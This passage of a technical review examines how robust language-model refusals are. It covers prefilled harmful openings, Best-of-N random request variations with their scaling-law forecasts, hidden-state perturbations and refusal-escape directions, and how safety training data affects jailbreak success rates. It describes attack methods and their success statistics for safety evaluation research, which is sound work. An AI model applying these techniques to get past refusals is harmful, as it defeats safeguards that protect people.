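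This argument isn't specific to safety, so it should also apply to pretraining, which uses the same kind of loss on long texts. Yet pretrained models learn to predict late tokens well. A token's position also doesn't change the number of layers between its loss and the weights. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report no values for it. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position and found them largest at the first few tokens, but they were fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers, which removes refusals instead of teaching them.

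Bach and colleagues measured the difference between finished models. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests, the KL divergence of the chat model from the base model fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. They also counted "base-favored" tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does.

| Request | Base-favored tokens, first three positions | Base-favored tokens, position 15 onwards |
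|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a harmful opening | 45 | 35 |
| Harmless | 30 | 25 |

Successful training can also produce base-favored tokens, although Bach and colleagues read them as signs of incomplete learning. If training cuts the probability of "Sure" from 0.80 to 0.05, "Sure" is base-favored. The count can therefore show that two models differ, but not whether training was complete. The most frequent base-favored tokens were end-of-text markers, brackets, line breaks and punctuation, and the count fell on harmless requests too, so much of the pattern may come from formatting. The comparison also paired a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may be unrelated to post-training.

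In a more informative experiment, they changed how the Llama 3.1 8B chat model chose tokens, lowering each token's score in proportion to how strongly the base model favored it. This exaggerates whatever post-training changed. With four prefilled tokens, the attack success rate dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. If post-training had changed nothing relevant to safety after those four tokens, exaggerating its changes should not have helped. The result suggests that training does affect later tokens, but too weakly to produce a refusal by itself.

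Incoherent text could also explain part of the drop. The intervention raised the KL divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10. In the longer preprint, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), human judges counted an answer as harmful only if it got the top score of 5, so a garbled answer would pass as safe. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, but most of those benchmarks are multiple-choice and wouldn't reveal garbled prose.

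Another model, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, also showed signs of safety behaviour late in its answers. Bach and colleagues prefilled its answers to 384 harmful requests. The model explicitly considered safety in 145 of its answers, usually after it had already written something harmful, and 136 of those 145 answers were still harmful.

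## How many random variations a refusal survives

Users who can't prefill an answer can still send the same request again. Sampling is random, so even a model that nearly always refuses will occasionally begin its answer some other way. Small changes to the request, such as misspellings or unusual capitalization, also sometimes make the model more likely to comply. A tester can measure alignment depth by sending random variations of a request and counting how many the model refuses.

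### From one attempt to many

Take a single harmful request, and let p be the probability that one random variation of it gets a harmful answer. This probability covers every random step: the choice of variation, the sampling of the answer and the judge's verdict. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

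ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success, so 90 attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, although no single attempt has become more effective. The chance passes 50% at 69 attempts. When the chance of success per attempt, p, is small, it takes about 0.69/p attempts to reach 50%, so a refusal that is a tenth as likely to fail on each attempt survives about ten times as many attempts.

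The attempts are independent only if each one uses a fresh variation. If a tester samples many answers to the same variation, their outcomes are correlated, and the formula overstates the risk. ASR@N measures how well a refusal withstands random variations, so it doesn't describe attackers who study each answer before choosing the next prompt. A skilled attacker may need far fewer attempts.

Randomly varying a harmful request gets past refusals much more often than repeating it unchanged. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made 500 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. With random changes to the text, the attack success rate was 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 to 22 times as high as with the unchanged text. When they sampled new answers to a variation that had already succeeded, only about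 20% were harmful, so the variation had made a harmful answer more likely, but the models still usually refused.

Repeating a request unchanged can be enough to jailbreak an older model. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 requests to the Llama 2 chat model 100 times. The attack success rate was 50% when a language model judged the responses and 100% under a cruder test that only checked for refusal phrases.

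### Averaging over requests

A test set contains many requests, and a model doesn't refuse them all equally firmly. For K requests with probabilities p₁ to p_K, the ASR is the average of the individual curves:

ASR@N = 1 − (1/K) · Σ (1 − p_i)^N.

Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request. Model B has a 20% chance of failing on each attempt for a tenth of the requests and a 0.01% chance for the rest.

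| Attempts per request | ASR, model A | ASR, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 18.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 66.9% |

A test with one attempt per request makes B look twice as bad as A. But almost all of B's failures come from the tenth of requests that it refuses weakly. Those refusals all break within a few dozen attempts, after which that tenth adds no new failures. A's refusals, by contrast, are all of middling strength.

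At a 50% threshold, A's alignment depth is 69 attempts and B's is about 5,900, but at a 5% threshold, A's is 6 and B's is 4. We can't work this out from the average probability of failure. If we put B's average of 2% into the formula for a single request, we get an ASR@1000 of almost 100%, when the true value is about 19%.

The same kind of reversal happens in real tests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, random text changes had a lower ASR than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained model, and at 1,000 attempts their ASR was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the model.

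### The power law

Measuring ASR@10,000 directly is expensive, so researchers have looked for a law that predicts it from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues found that their curves roughly followed a power law,

−ln(ASR@N) = a · N^−b,

where a and b depend on the model and the type of variation. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt with the plain request had an ASR of 0.6%. With random variations, the ASR was 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. Those last two values imply that b is about 0.28, so ten times as many attempts multiply −ln(ASR) by 0.53. If the law continued to hold, the ASR at 100,000 attempts would be about 88%.

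Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the final ASR, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, and GPT-4o's refusals failed faster than the law predicted.

Average survival across requests follows a power law even though each request's probability of surviving N attempts falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. Let p be the probability that a single attempt breaks a given request's refusal. After N attempts, almost all requests with p well above 1/N have broken and almost all with p well below 1/N have survived, so the surviving share is roughly the share with p below 1/N. If that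 share shrinks as a power of 1/N, the average follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a power law for large N requires this concentration of very firm refusals near p = 0.

This also explains why Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model was an exception, with an attack success rate that rose faster than any power law. The model complied with every request in the test set within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very firm refusals slowed the average's rise.

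### The Beta model

Feng and colleagues turn this explanation into a forecasting method. They assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density proportional to p^(b−1) · (1 − p)^(c−1). Averaging the single-request formula over this distribution gives, for large N,

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [ Γ(b + c) / Γ(c) ] · N^−b,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exponent b is the one in the power law, and it now has a meaning: the smaller b is, the more requests have p close to zero, and the more slowly the ASR approaches 100%. (A remark in the paper that a small exponent makes risk grow rapidly contradicts its own theorem.)

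With b = 0.4 and c = 4, for example, the ASR is 9% at one attempt, about 73% at 100 and about 89% at 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of refusals that survive to 40% of its previous value.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR at 1,000 for three attacks, two models and two judges, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the single-request formula, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk for requests that have not yet broken. A request with a true p of 0.2% will probably survive 100 attempts, and the simpler method then puts its chance of ever breaking at zero, although it has an 86% chance of breaking within 1,000.

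### From polynomial to exponential growth

A power law requires some requests to have p arbitrarily close to zero. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work out what happens if none do. Suppose even the firmest refusal fails with at least some minimum probability. If −μ is the natural logarithm of the highest probability of a safe answer, the surviving share for large N is

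1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^−ν · e^−μN.

Without a minimum, μ is zero and the power law remains. With a minimum of 0.1% per attempt, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor is 0.90 at 100 attempts, 0.37 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000, so it has little effect at first but dominates later.

Halder and colleagues varied both the strength of the attack and the number of attempts. For mid-sized models such as Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 32B, the surviving share fell roughly as a power law in the number of attempts when the request stood alone, and exponentially when they added strong adversarial text to the prompt. They interpret this to mean that such text raises the probability of failure even for the firmest refusals. They also derive both regimes from a model in the physics of disordered magnets, but the formula above requires only the assumption about the minimum.

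### Refusals as barriers

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenges both the power law and this reading of the exponential. Biroli's model treats a refusal as a barrier that each attempt has some chance of crossing. For one variation of one request, the probability of a harmful answer is

p = e^−(α + η/T),

capped at 1. Here α is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request, η is an extra height that depends on the variation, and T is the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random. The extra height follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/β, so with a small β most variations face a high extra barrier, while a few face almost none.

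Both α and β differ between requests, and five parameters describe how:

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ_α | Average fixed barrier |
| σ_α | Spread of the fixed barrier between requests |
| μ_β | Average of ln β, the model's susceptibility to variations |
| σ_β | Spread of that susceptibility between requests |
| ρ | Correlation between the fixed barrier and the susceptibility |

Averaging p over all variations of a request gives the probability that one random variation succeeds. The effective barrier E is minus the natural logarithm of that probability:

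E = α + ln( 1 + 1/(βT) ).

At an effective barrier of 0, every attempt succeeds. Each increase of 2.3 in the barrier divides the probability of success by ten, so a firm refusal survives about ten times as many attempts.

Biroli fitted the five parameters to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. To vary a request, Biroli added random noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts the request's tokens. This noise is a convenient source of random variation, but it changes the model's earliest internal values rather than the text. On one model, random changes to the request's characters gave curves of the same form with different parameters.

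The most useful comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B base model and its instruct version, which has been through post-training. The mean effective barrier is 0.72 for the base model and 4.40 for the instruct model. For a typical request, about 49% of attempts therefore succeed against the base model and 1.2% against the instruct model. An attacker needs about 56 attempts for an even chance of at least one success against the instruct model, compared with about one against the base model.

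The parameters also show that the instruct model's resistance comes from both a fixed barrier and an extra height that differs from one variation to the next. The fixed barrier averages 2.14, so even the most favourable variation of a typical request succeeds only 12% of the time. The extra height lowers the average success rate to just over 1%. In the base model, both the barrier and the extra height are close to zero.

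Sampling at other temperatures provides some evidence for this two-part model, in which temperature affects the extra height but not the fixed barrier. Biroli used fits made at T = 1 to predict success rates for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at four other temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of a rival formula that divides the whole barrier by the temperature.

### Forecasting 10,000 variations

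In Biroli's model, the effective barriers of different requests follow roughly a bell curve. A bell curve has fewer extremely firm refusals than the Beta distribution, so the surviving share should fall increasingly faster than a power law. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent did rise, from 0.33 at 30 variations to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000, so a single power law can't fit the whole range. Doubling the number of variations removes about 20% of the surviving requests at the lowest exponent and about 46% at the highest.

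Biroli then fitted each law to at most 100 variations per request and compared its forecasts with separate runs of 10,000. For the two Qwen instruct models, Biroli's forecasts of the surviving share were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model's forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9. On the 3B model, the two laws did equally well up to about 300 variations.

This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but the forecast required more answers than the run it predicted. For the fit, Biroli sampled 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 per request, while the predicted run had only 10,000. Feng and colleagues used 100 answers per request and forecast only up to 1,000, so their small errors don't conflict with the Beta model's larger errors in Biroli's test.

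Biroli also fitted the law to half of the requests and used it to predict results for the other half, for two models and three ways of labelling harm. In five of the six cases, the forecasts were off by a factor of less than 1.3. In the sixth, where one or two requests dominated the end of the curve, they were off by a factor of almost three. The Beta model's forecasts were worse in all six cases.

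### Does the crossover belong to the model?

Biroli's data also show a sudden change to exponential decay at large N, but Biroli attributes it to the size of the test set. With K requests, the surviving share is an average of K exponentials. Eventually every request except the hardest has almost certainly broken, and what remains is a single exponential:

1 − ASR@N ≈ (1 − p_min)^N / K.

Here p_min is the failure probability of the hardest request. A finite set always has a hardest request, so its curve must eventually become exponential for any model. Biroli places this change at about 1/p_min attempts, which was about 110 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of 400 requests.

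Biroli drew random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the change came at a larger N as the subsets grew. If it were a property of the model, it should come at the same N whatever the size of the test set. The change also depends on the judge, because a judge that wrongly flags some refusals gives every request a minimum rate of apparent failure. With a stricter judge, the fitted law put the change for the same model at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment.

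This weakens the case that real models have a built-in minimum probability of failure, but it doesn't establish what caused the change Halder and colleagues saw. Biroli tested random noise, while Halder and colleagues compared plain requests with requests that carried strong adversarial text. Such text could raise p for every request, including the hardest, and bring the finite-set effect into the range they measured. It could also create a real minimum. Repeating their experiment with larger sets of requests would help distinguish these explanations, because the change would stay in place as the set grew if the minimum were real.

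### What the noise settings show

The barriers of different models are not directly comparable, because Biroli chose the amount of noise separately for each model, aiming for the median request to break in 1% to 5% of attempts. A request that breaks in 5% of attempts has an effective barrier of 3.0, and one that breaks in 1% has a barrier of 4.6, so this tuning largely determines the mean barrier before the fit begins. The noise settings below are in the raw units of each model's embeddings.

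| Model | Noise | Mean effective barrier | Spread between requests | Success per attempt, typical request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.038 | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.048 | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.015 | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B chat model | 0.080 | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% |

The four post-trained models have barriers in or near the tuning's target range. Gemma and Llama have similar barriers, 3.03 and 2.75, but Gemma received more than five times as much noise. Because the scale of embeddings differs by about a factor of ten between model families, neither the barriers nor the noise levels can show which of these two models is more robust.

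Small changes in the noise can also have large effects. Llama's median success rate was 0% at a noise setting of 0.013 and 18% at 0.017. In Biroli's tests of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the mean barrier fell from 6.77 at the lowest setting to about 3.0 to 3.4 at the four highest. This means the refusal of a typical request survived about 600 variations at the lowest setting and fewer than 25 at those four. Beyond a certain point, more noise no longer helped the attack, because it damaged the request itself and the answers became incoherent.

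In the same sweep, the 3B Qwen model's average fixed barrier fell from 5.00 to 1.40 as the noise increased, with no change in training. Biroli observes that Gemma's resistance comes mostly from the fixed barrier and Llama's mostly from the extra height, and suggests that different post-training methods may lead to different kinds of defence. The Qwen result means that some of this contrast could come from the noise settings instead.

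This objection does not apply to the comparison between the Qwen2.5-7B base and instruct models, because both received noise of 0.038. The base model is an exception to the tuning, with a typical success rate of 49%, far outside the 1% to 5% band. If less noise could have brought it into that band, its barrier would have looked much like the instruct model's, and the tuning would have hidden the effect of post-training. But probably no amount of noise could have done so, because base models often comply with unaltered harmful requests.

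The pair is limited evidence that weaker training makes refusals easier to break. It compares no post-training with full post-training, with no model in between. Biroli also tested the base model on only 100 requests, with 40 variations of each and 20 answers per variation, and doesn't report how often either model complied without noise. Part of the difference in barriers may exist simply because the instruct model refuses plain requests and the base model doesn't. The size of a barrier also depends on the judge. On identical answers from the 3B model, switching to a stricter judge raised the barrier from 3.07 to 6.53.

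At the same noise level of 0.038, the barrier was 3.41 for the 3B Qwen instruct model and 4.40 for the 7B one. The larger model's refusals seem to survive more variations, but the two models' embeddings may differ in scale, and the models probably differ in more than size.

### Why the spread matters as well as the mean

The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the effective barrier across requests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a request one standard deviation below the mean has a barrier of 2.64, and its refusal has an even chance of breaking within about 9 attempts, while a request one standard deviation above the mean has a barrier of 6.16 and takes about 330 attempts to reach the same odds. The base model's spread is much smaller, so post-training raised the average barrier but made protection far more uneven across requests.

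We can isolate the effect of the spread by comparing two imaginary models, both with a mean barrier of 4.40. In one, every request has exactly this barrier. In the other, the barriers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.76.

| Attempts per request | ASR, no spread | ASR, spread of 1.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.6% |

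The uneven model fails about four times as often at the first attempt, because its weakest refusals break easily. After 1,000 attempts, it still refuses 7% of requests, while the even model refuses almost none. Models A and B showed the same pattern, but with two groups of requests instead of a continuous range. The mean barrier without its spread isn't enough to predict how a model will hold up under more attempts than the tester made.

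Some of the unevenness may come from the subject of the request. On HarmBench, the mean barrier of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ranged from 2.6 to 3.8 across six categories of harm, but the differences were no longer statistically significant under stricter judging.

Biroli concludes that a wide spread can help a defender against someone who can make very many attempts, though it leaves some requests easy to jailbreak. This holds only if all requests matter equally, which is how the ASR counts them. If the weak tenth of model B's requests concerned mild insults, B would be the safer model for almost any purpose. But B could be dangerous despite its ASR of 19% after 1,000 attempts if those requests concerned weapons, because its refusals of them would fail within the first few dozen attempts.

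## How much disturbance inside the network a refusal survives

Every change to a prompt affects the answer through the network's internal values. Disturbing those values directly, and measuring how much disturbance it takes to stop the refusal, can show how close a model came to answering.

### Activations and the refusal direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. For each token, every layer receives a list of several thousand numbers, adds its own results to them and passes the list on. These numbers are called activations, and the list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

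A hidden state is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and a refusal direction is a direction in this space that separates refusing from complying. In 2024, Arditi and co-authors reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) also cites Zhou and co-authors, who found that pretrained models can already recognize harmful requests and that safety training links this recognition to refusing. If so, safety training may need to change very little inside the network.

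A small shift in the hidden state can end a refusal that depends on one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score r·h is above a threshold c, where h is its hidden state and r is a refusal direction of length 1. The shortest shift that ends the refusal points opposite to r, and its length is the margin, r·h − c. With a score of 5 and a threshold of 3, the margin is 2. Now suppose the model has four such directions at right angles to each other, each with a margin of 2, and refuses if any of the four scores is above its threshold. A shift must lower all four scores to their thresholds to end the refusal, so the shortest one has length √(4 · 2²) = 4. With k such directions, the shortest shift is √k times as long as with one.

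A random shift usually changes the score much less than the best shift of the same length. In a space of d dimensions, a random shift of length L typically moves the score along a fixed direction by about L/√d. With 4,096 dimensions, a random shift has to be about 64 times as long as the best one to have the same effect. A refusal can therefore survive large random shifts and still fail under a small, well-chosen one. Real networks are more complicated because later layers process the shifted state nonlinearly.

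### Random shifts of a hidden state

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, tested 12 open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. While a model wrote its answer, they added a random vector to the hidden state at one layer, then repeated the test for every other layer.

Their first measure is the negative log-likelihood of the model's original response y to the request x:

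NLL = −Σ ln π(y_t | x, y_<t).

If a refusal has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, its NLL is 4.5. A shift that lowers these probabilities to 0.6 raises the NLL to 10.2 and makes the refusal about 300 times less likely. Gu and colleagues found that random shifts consistently raised the NLL of safe responses. This shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not that it stopped refusing, because switching from "I can't help" to "I'm unable to help" would also raise the NLL.

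They therefore had another model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, judge the new answers. Without shifts, the instruct models in the table below almost never gave harmful answers.

| Model | Harmful answers at the most vulnerable layer | Requests that broke at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 55% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 45% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 69% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 41% | 96% |

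Gu and colleagues conclude that safety training changes what models write but leaves their internal representations fragile.

The last column overstates this fragility because it gives each request one attempt per layer, 28 for Qwen and 32 for Llama. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 28 attempts would break 95% of refusals. The attempts aren't independent, since different layers tend to break the same requests, but the column is still an ASR@28 or ASR@32. The judge's mistakes also accumulate across layers. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 sampled responses. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers at random, the rate over 28 layers would be 76% even with no harmful answers. The judge rarely flagged the instruct models' ordinary refusals, but it may do worse on text from a disturbed network.

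The rate at the most vulnerable layer is more informative, although it varies with the random draw. In three draws, it was 42%, 56% and 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 66%, 60% and 55% for the base model. The averages, 54% and 60%, are too close to show that post-training made any difference under this disturbance.

The shifts were also large, although Gu and colleagues describe them as small. They rescaled each random vector to the same mean and standard deviation as the hidden state they added it to, which makes the two equally long. If the mean is close to zero, the two are also nearly perpendicular, so their sum points about 45 degrees away from the original hidden state. But in 4,096 dimensions, a random shift of this size changes the score along any one refusal direction by only about 1/64 of the hidden state's length. Either the refusal scores were barely above the threshold for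 refusing, or the shifts disrupted much more of the computation than the refusal signal.

These success rates come from one size of shift, so they don't show how large a shift a refusal survives. Gu and colleagues varied the size only in a small test on a Llama 3.2 3B base model that measured the NLL on 20 samples. The NLL was much more sensitive to shifts in a direction chosen from the model's gradients than to random shifts. In the main test, directions chosen this way raised the success rate at the most vulnerable layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 41% to 82%. This fits the geometric argument that the margin is thinner in some directions than in most.

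### From a refused request to an answered one

Chen and colleagues pair a harmful request that the model refused with a jailbreak version that it answered. They line up the tokens of the two prompts, fill the gaps with placeholders whose embeddings are all zeros, and move in a straight line from the refused prompt's embeddings to the jailbreak's. Most points on this path don't correspond to any text a user could enter. A judge model checks the answers along the way, and the measure is the fraction of the path covered before the first answer that isn't a refusal.

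Chen and colleagues collected 100 pairs for each combination of five models and five jailbreak methods. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B often stopped refusing within the first 5% of the path. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 often kept refusing until between 20% and 60% of the path. They infer that the two Qwen models are more vulnerable to small changes around a harmful request.

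However, 5% of the path may be a large disturbance. Before each main computation, these models rescale every token's hidden state to a standard size. A token that appears only in the jailbreak version starts as zeros and reaches 5% of its final embedding at the 5% mark. Rescaling can bring it close to full strength, so the first layer may be working with almost the complete added text. This makes the fraction of the path a poor measure of how large the disturbance is. Llama and Gemma rescale too, so this alone doesn't explain why their refusals lasted longer.

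Another weakness of the comparison between models is that Chen and colleagues traced only successful jailbreaks, so every path had to end in an answer and each model had its own set of pairs. A model that resisted almost every jailbreak could still stop refusing early in the paths for the few that worked. The judge also counted anything other than a refusal as success, including an incoherent answer to a meaningless mixture of embeddings.

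The study's main theoretical idea is the refusal-escape direction. Let g be the direction in the input embeddings that moves the model fastest from refusing towards answering, and let u be a direction of length 1 that changes how harmful the model takes the request to be. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after removing the part along u:

R = g − (g·u) u.

If g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then R = (0, 4), and a push along R moves the model towards answering without changing its estimate of how harmful the request is. If refusals depended only on that estimate, R would be zero. Chen and colleagues report that R accounted for nearly all of the local movement towards answering, across models and jailbreak methods.

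For most of their data, this result follows from how they chose u. They used the model's own g at the original request, before adding placeholders, so u is zero at every placeholder. Three of the five jailbreak methods add text around an unchanged request, so the path changes only the added tokens. Because u is zero there, R accounts for essentially all of the movement whatever the model does. The result therefore doesn't show that the model still recognized the harm. The other two methods reword the request itself, but u still comes from the refusal behaviour and isn't an independent measure of perceived harm. Chen and colleagues call for more independent measures in future work.

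Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a network can't remove all refusal-escape directions around harmful requests and still behave as intended on harmless ones. The proof assumes that the relevant quantities are analytic functions, whose values in any small region determine their values throughout the connected region around it. If R is exactly zero near harmful requests, it must therefore be zero near harmless ones too, which conflicts with the intended behavior there unless that behavior also requires R to be zero. But a defender doesn't need R to be exactly zero, and they acknowledge that making it small enough may suffice.

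### Does separation predict robustness?

If safety training works by separating harmful from harmless requests inside the network, a wider gap between them might let refusals survive more disturbance. Haldar and colleagues measure this gap without disturbing the network. They fit a normal distribution to the last-layer hidden states for harmful prompts and another to those for harmless prompts, then compute the Bhattacharyya distance between the two. This distance is minus the natural logarithm of a measure of the distributions' overlap, so it is zero when they are identical. In one dimension, two normal distributions with the same standard deviation have a distance of 2 if their means are four standard deviations apart and 8 if they are eight apart.

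Haldar and colleagues trained five models with DPO and with three methods that learn from single answers labelled good or bad: KTO, BCO and their own KLDO. The training data had 628 harmful and 628 harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the separation after training, followed by the ASR on AdvBench.

| Starting model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.91 / 6.2% | 3.71 / 13.3% | 6.50 / 4.7% | 5.75 / 10.8% |
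| Llama 2 7B | 3.67 / 21.2% | 4.06 / 3.3% | 3.43 / 0.0% | 4.42 / 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.20 / 5.0% | 1.76 / 4.2% | 2.91 / 1.7% | 10.13 / 2.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02 / 87.7% | 5.01 / 40.4% | 8.94 / 3.1% | 5.98 / 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.10 / 4.6% | 4.25 / 1.0% | 11.77 / 0.6% | 9.19 / 0.2% |

The reported correlation between separation and ASR is −0.44 (p = 0.027), so separation accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The paper's plot uses the logarithm of the ASR, which gives a stronger correlation. Recalculated from the table, the correlation is about −0.30 for the ASR itself and −0.54 for its logarithm, leaving out the one model with an ASR of zero. The version with the widest separation also had the lowest ASR for only one of the five starting models. BCO on Llama 2 had the lowest ASR in the table, even though it had the narrowest separation of the four Llama 2 versions.

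A second experiment, which changed only the training data for Llama 3.2 1B, gives better evidence of a link. In the data behind the table's Llama 3.2 1B results, the rejected answer to a harmless prompt was a refusal. Haldar and colleagues also trained the model on preference data, in which the rejected answer was just less helpful. With all four methods, the refusal data gave a 15% to 133% higher separation and a 30% to 59% lower ASR than the preference data. However, the DPO and KLDO versions trained on the preference data both had a separation of 2.53 but had ASRs of 8.8% and 22.1%, so separation still didn't determine the ASR.

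These rates also may not measure resistance to jailbreaks. The AdvBench prompt that Haldar and colleagues print is a plain request for a tutorial on manipulating people. If the other prompts were plain too, the ASR measures only how often a model fails to refuse an ordinary harmful request. Separation would then roughly indicate whether a model refuses, but its relation to alignment depth would remain untested. A direct test would shift the hidden states of these models by increasing amounts and check whether refusals survive larger shifts in models with wider separation.

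### Controls on harmless behaviour

Shifting a network's hidden state can reveal that a refusal is easily disrupted. This matters even if no user can apply the shift directly, because some prompt might have a similar effect. But a large enough shift breaks any behaviour, including grammar and arithmetic. To show that refusals are especially fragile, a tester has to compare how the same shift affects refusals and harmless tasks.

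Suppose a shift breaks half of a model's refusals. If the model still solves 95 of 100 arithmetic problems that it solved before, its refusals are much more fragile than its arithmetic. If it solves only 50, they are about equally fragile. A tester can also increase the shift in steps and compare the sizes at which refusals and correct answers each fall by half. Testers can check harmless requests too. If the shift causes as many new refusals of harmless requests as new answers to harmful ones, it has probably just made the model's decision noisier.

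Gu and colleagues checked the shifted models' text only for perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token, which rises when text becomes less predictable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 4.0 to 7.8, so the text probably stayed fluent, though it could still be wrong. For the two Llama 3.1 8B models, average perplexity was about 700 to 1,500 with or without the shift, far too high to reveal much about fluency. The paper's tests of mathematics and common-sense reasoning measured the effects of a training method based on these shifts, not of the shifts themselves. Its success rates could therefore mean either that refusals have unusually thin margins or that the models tolerate few shifts of this size on any task.

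Chen and colleagues have no harmless control either, and leave comparisons with harmless rewordings and failed jailbreaks to future work. Haldar and colleagues did not disturb the network, so they needed no such control, but they did check whether their trained models remained useful by having GPT-4o compare how the models answered ordinary requests. Of the four Gemma versions, the BCO model had the lowest ASR, at 1.7%, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of the KLDO model only 12.6% of the time.

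## Whether models with more or different safety training are harder to jailbreak

A direct test of the claim would train copies of one base model on different amounts of safety data and measure how much perturbation it takes to break each copy's refusals. No published study seems to have measured alignment depth this way. The studies that vary the amount of safety data test every model with the same fixed attacks, so they can show whether the ASR falls with more data, but not how much more perturbation is needed to break a refusal.

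### Varying the amount of safety data

Meta's six versions of Llama 2 differ only in their amount of safety data, but Meta compared them with its own reward models, not by attack success rate (ASR). *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a similar experiment with supervised fine-tuning, in which researchers mixed different amounts of WildJailbreak, a safety dataset with 262,000 prompts and answers, into a general instruction-tuning dataset. WildJailbreak contains plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of them, and harmless prompts that resemble both. With more of this data, the models gradually became safer against both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, without losing general ability. Training on plain harmful requests alone also improved resistance to jailbreaks, but training on both kinds worked best.

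This is good evidence that more safety training helps, although some of the added examples were jailbreaks, so the models had been trained on the kind of attack used in the test. Adding more examples of ordinary refusals may help much less. The Mistral model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on such examples refused every plain request, but still usually complied when its response was prefilled with a harmful opening.

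The content of safety training examples can matter more than their number. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trains a model to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. A model trained on 63,000 examples in this format resisted several kinds of jailbreak better than a model trained on all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples.

A few safety examples may be enough to make a model refuse if it has learned to refuse before. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studies models that lose their refusals during harmless reasoning training. Adding as few as 50 safety examples with written-out reasoning brought the attack success rate (ASR) down to a low level. These models had safety training before the reasoning training, so the 50 examples may have restored old refusals more than they taught new ones.

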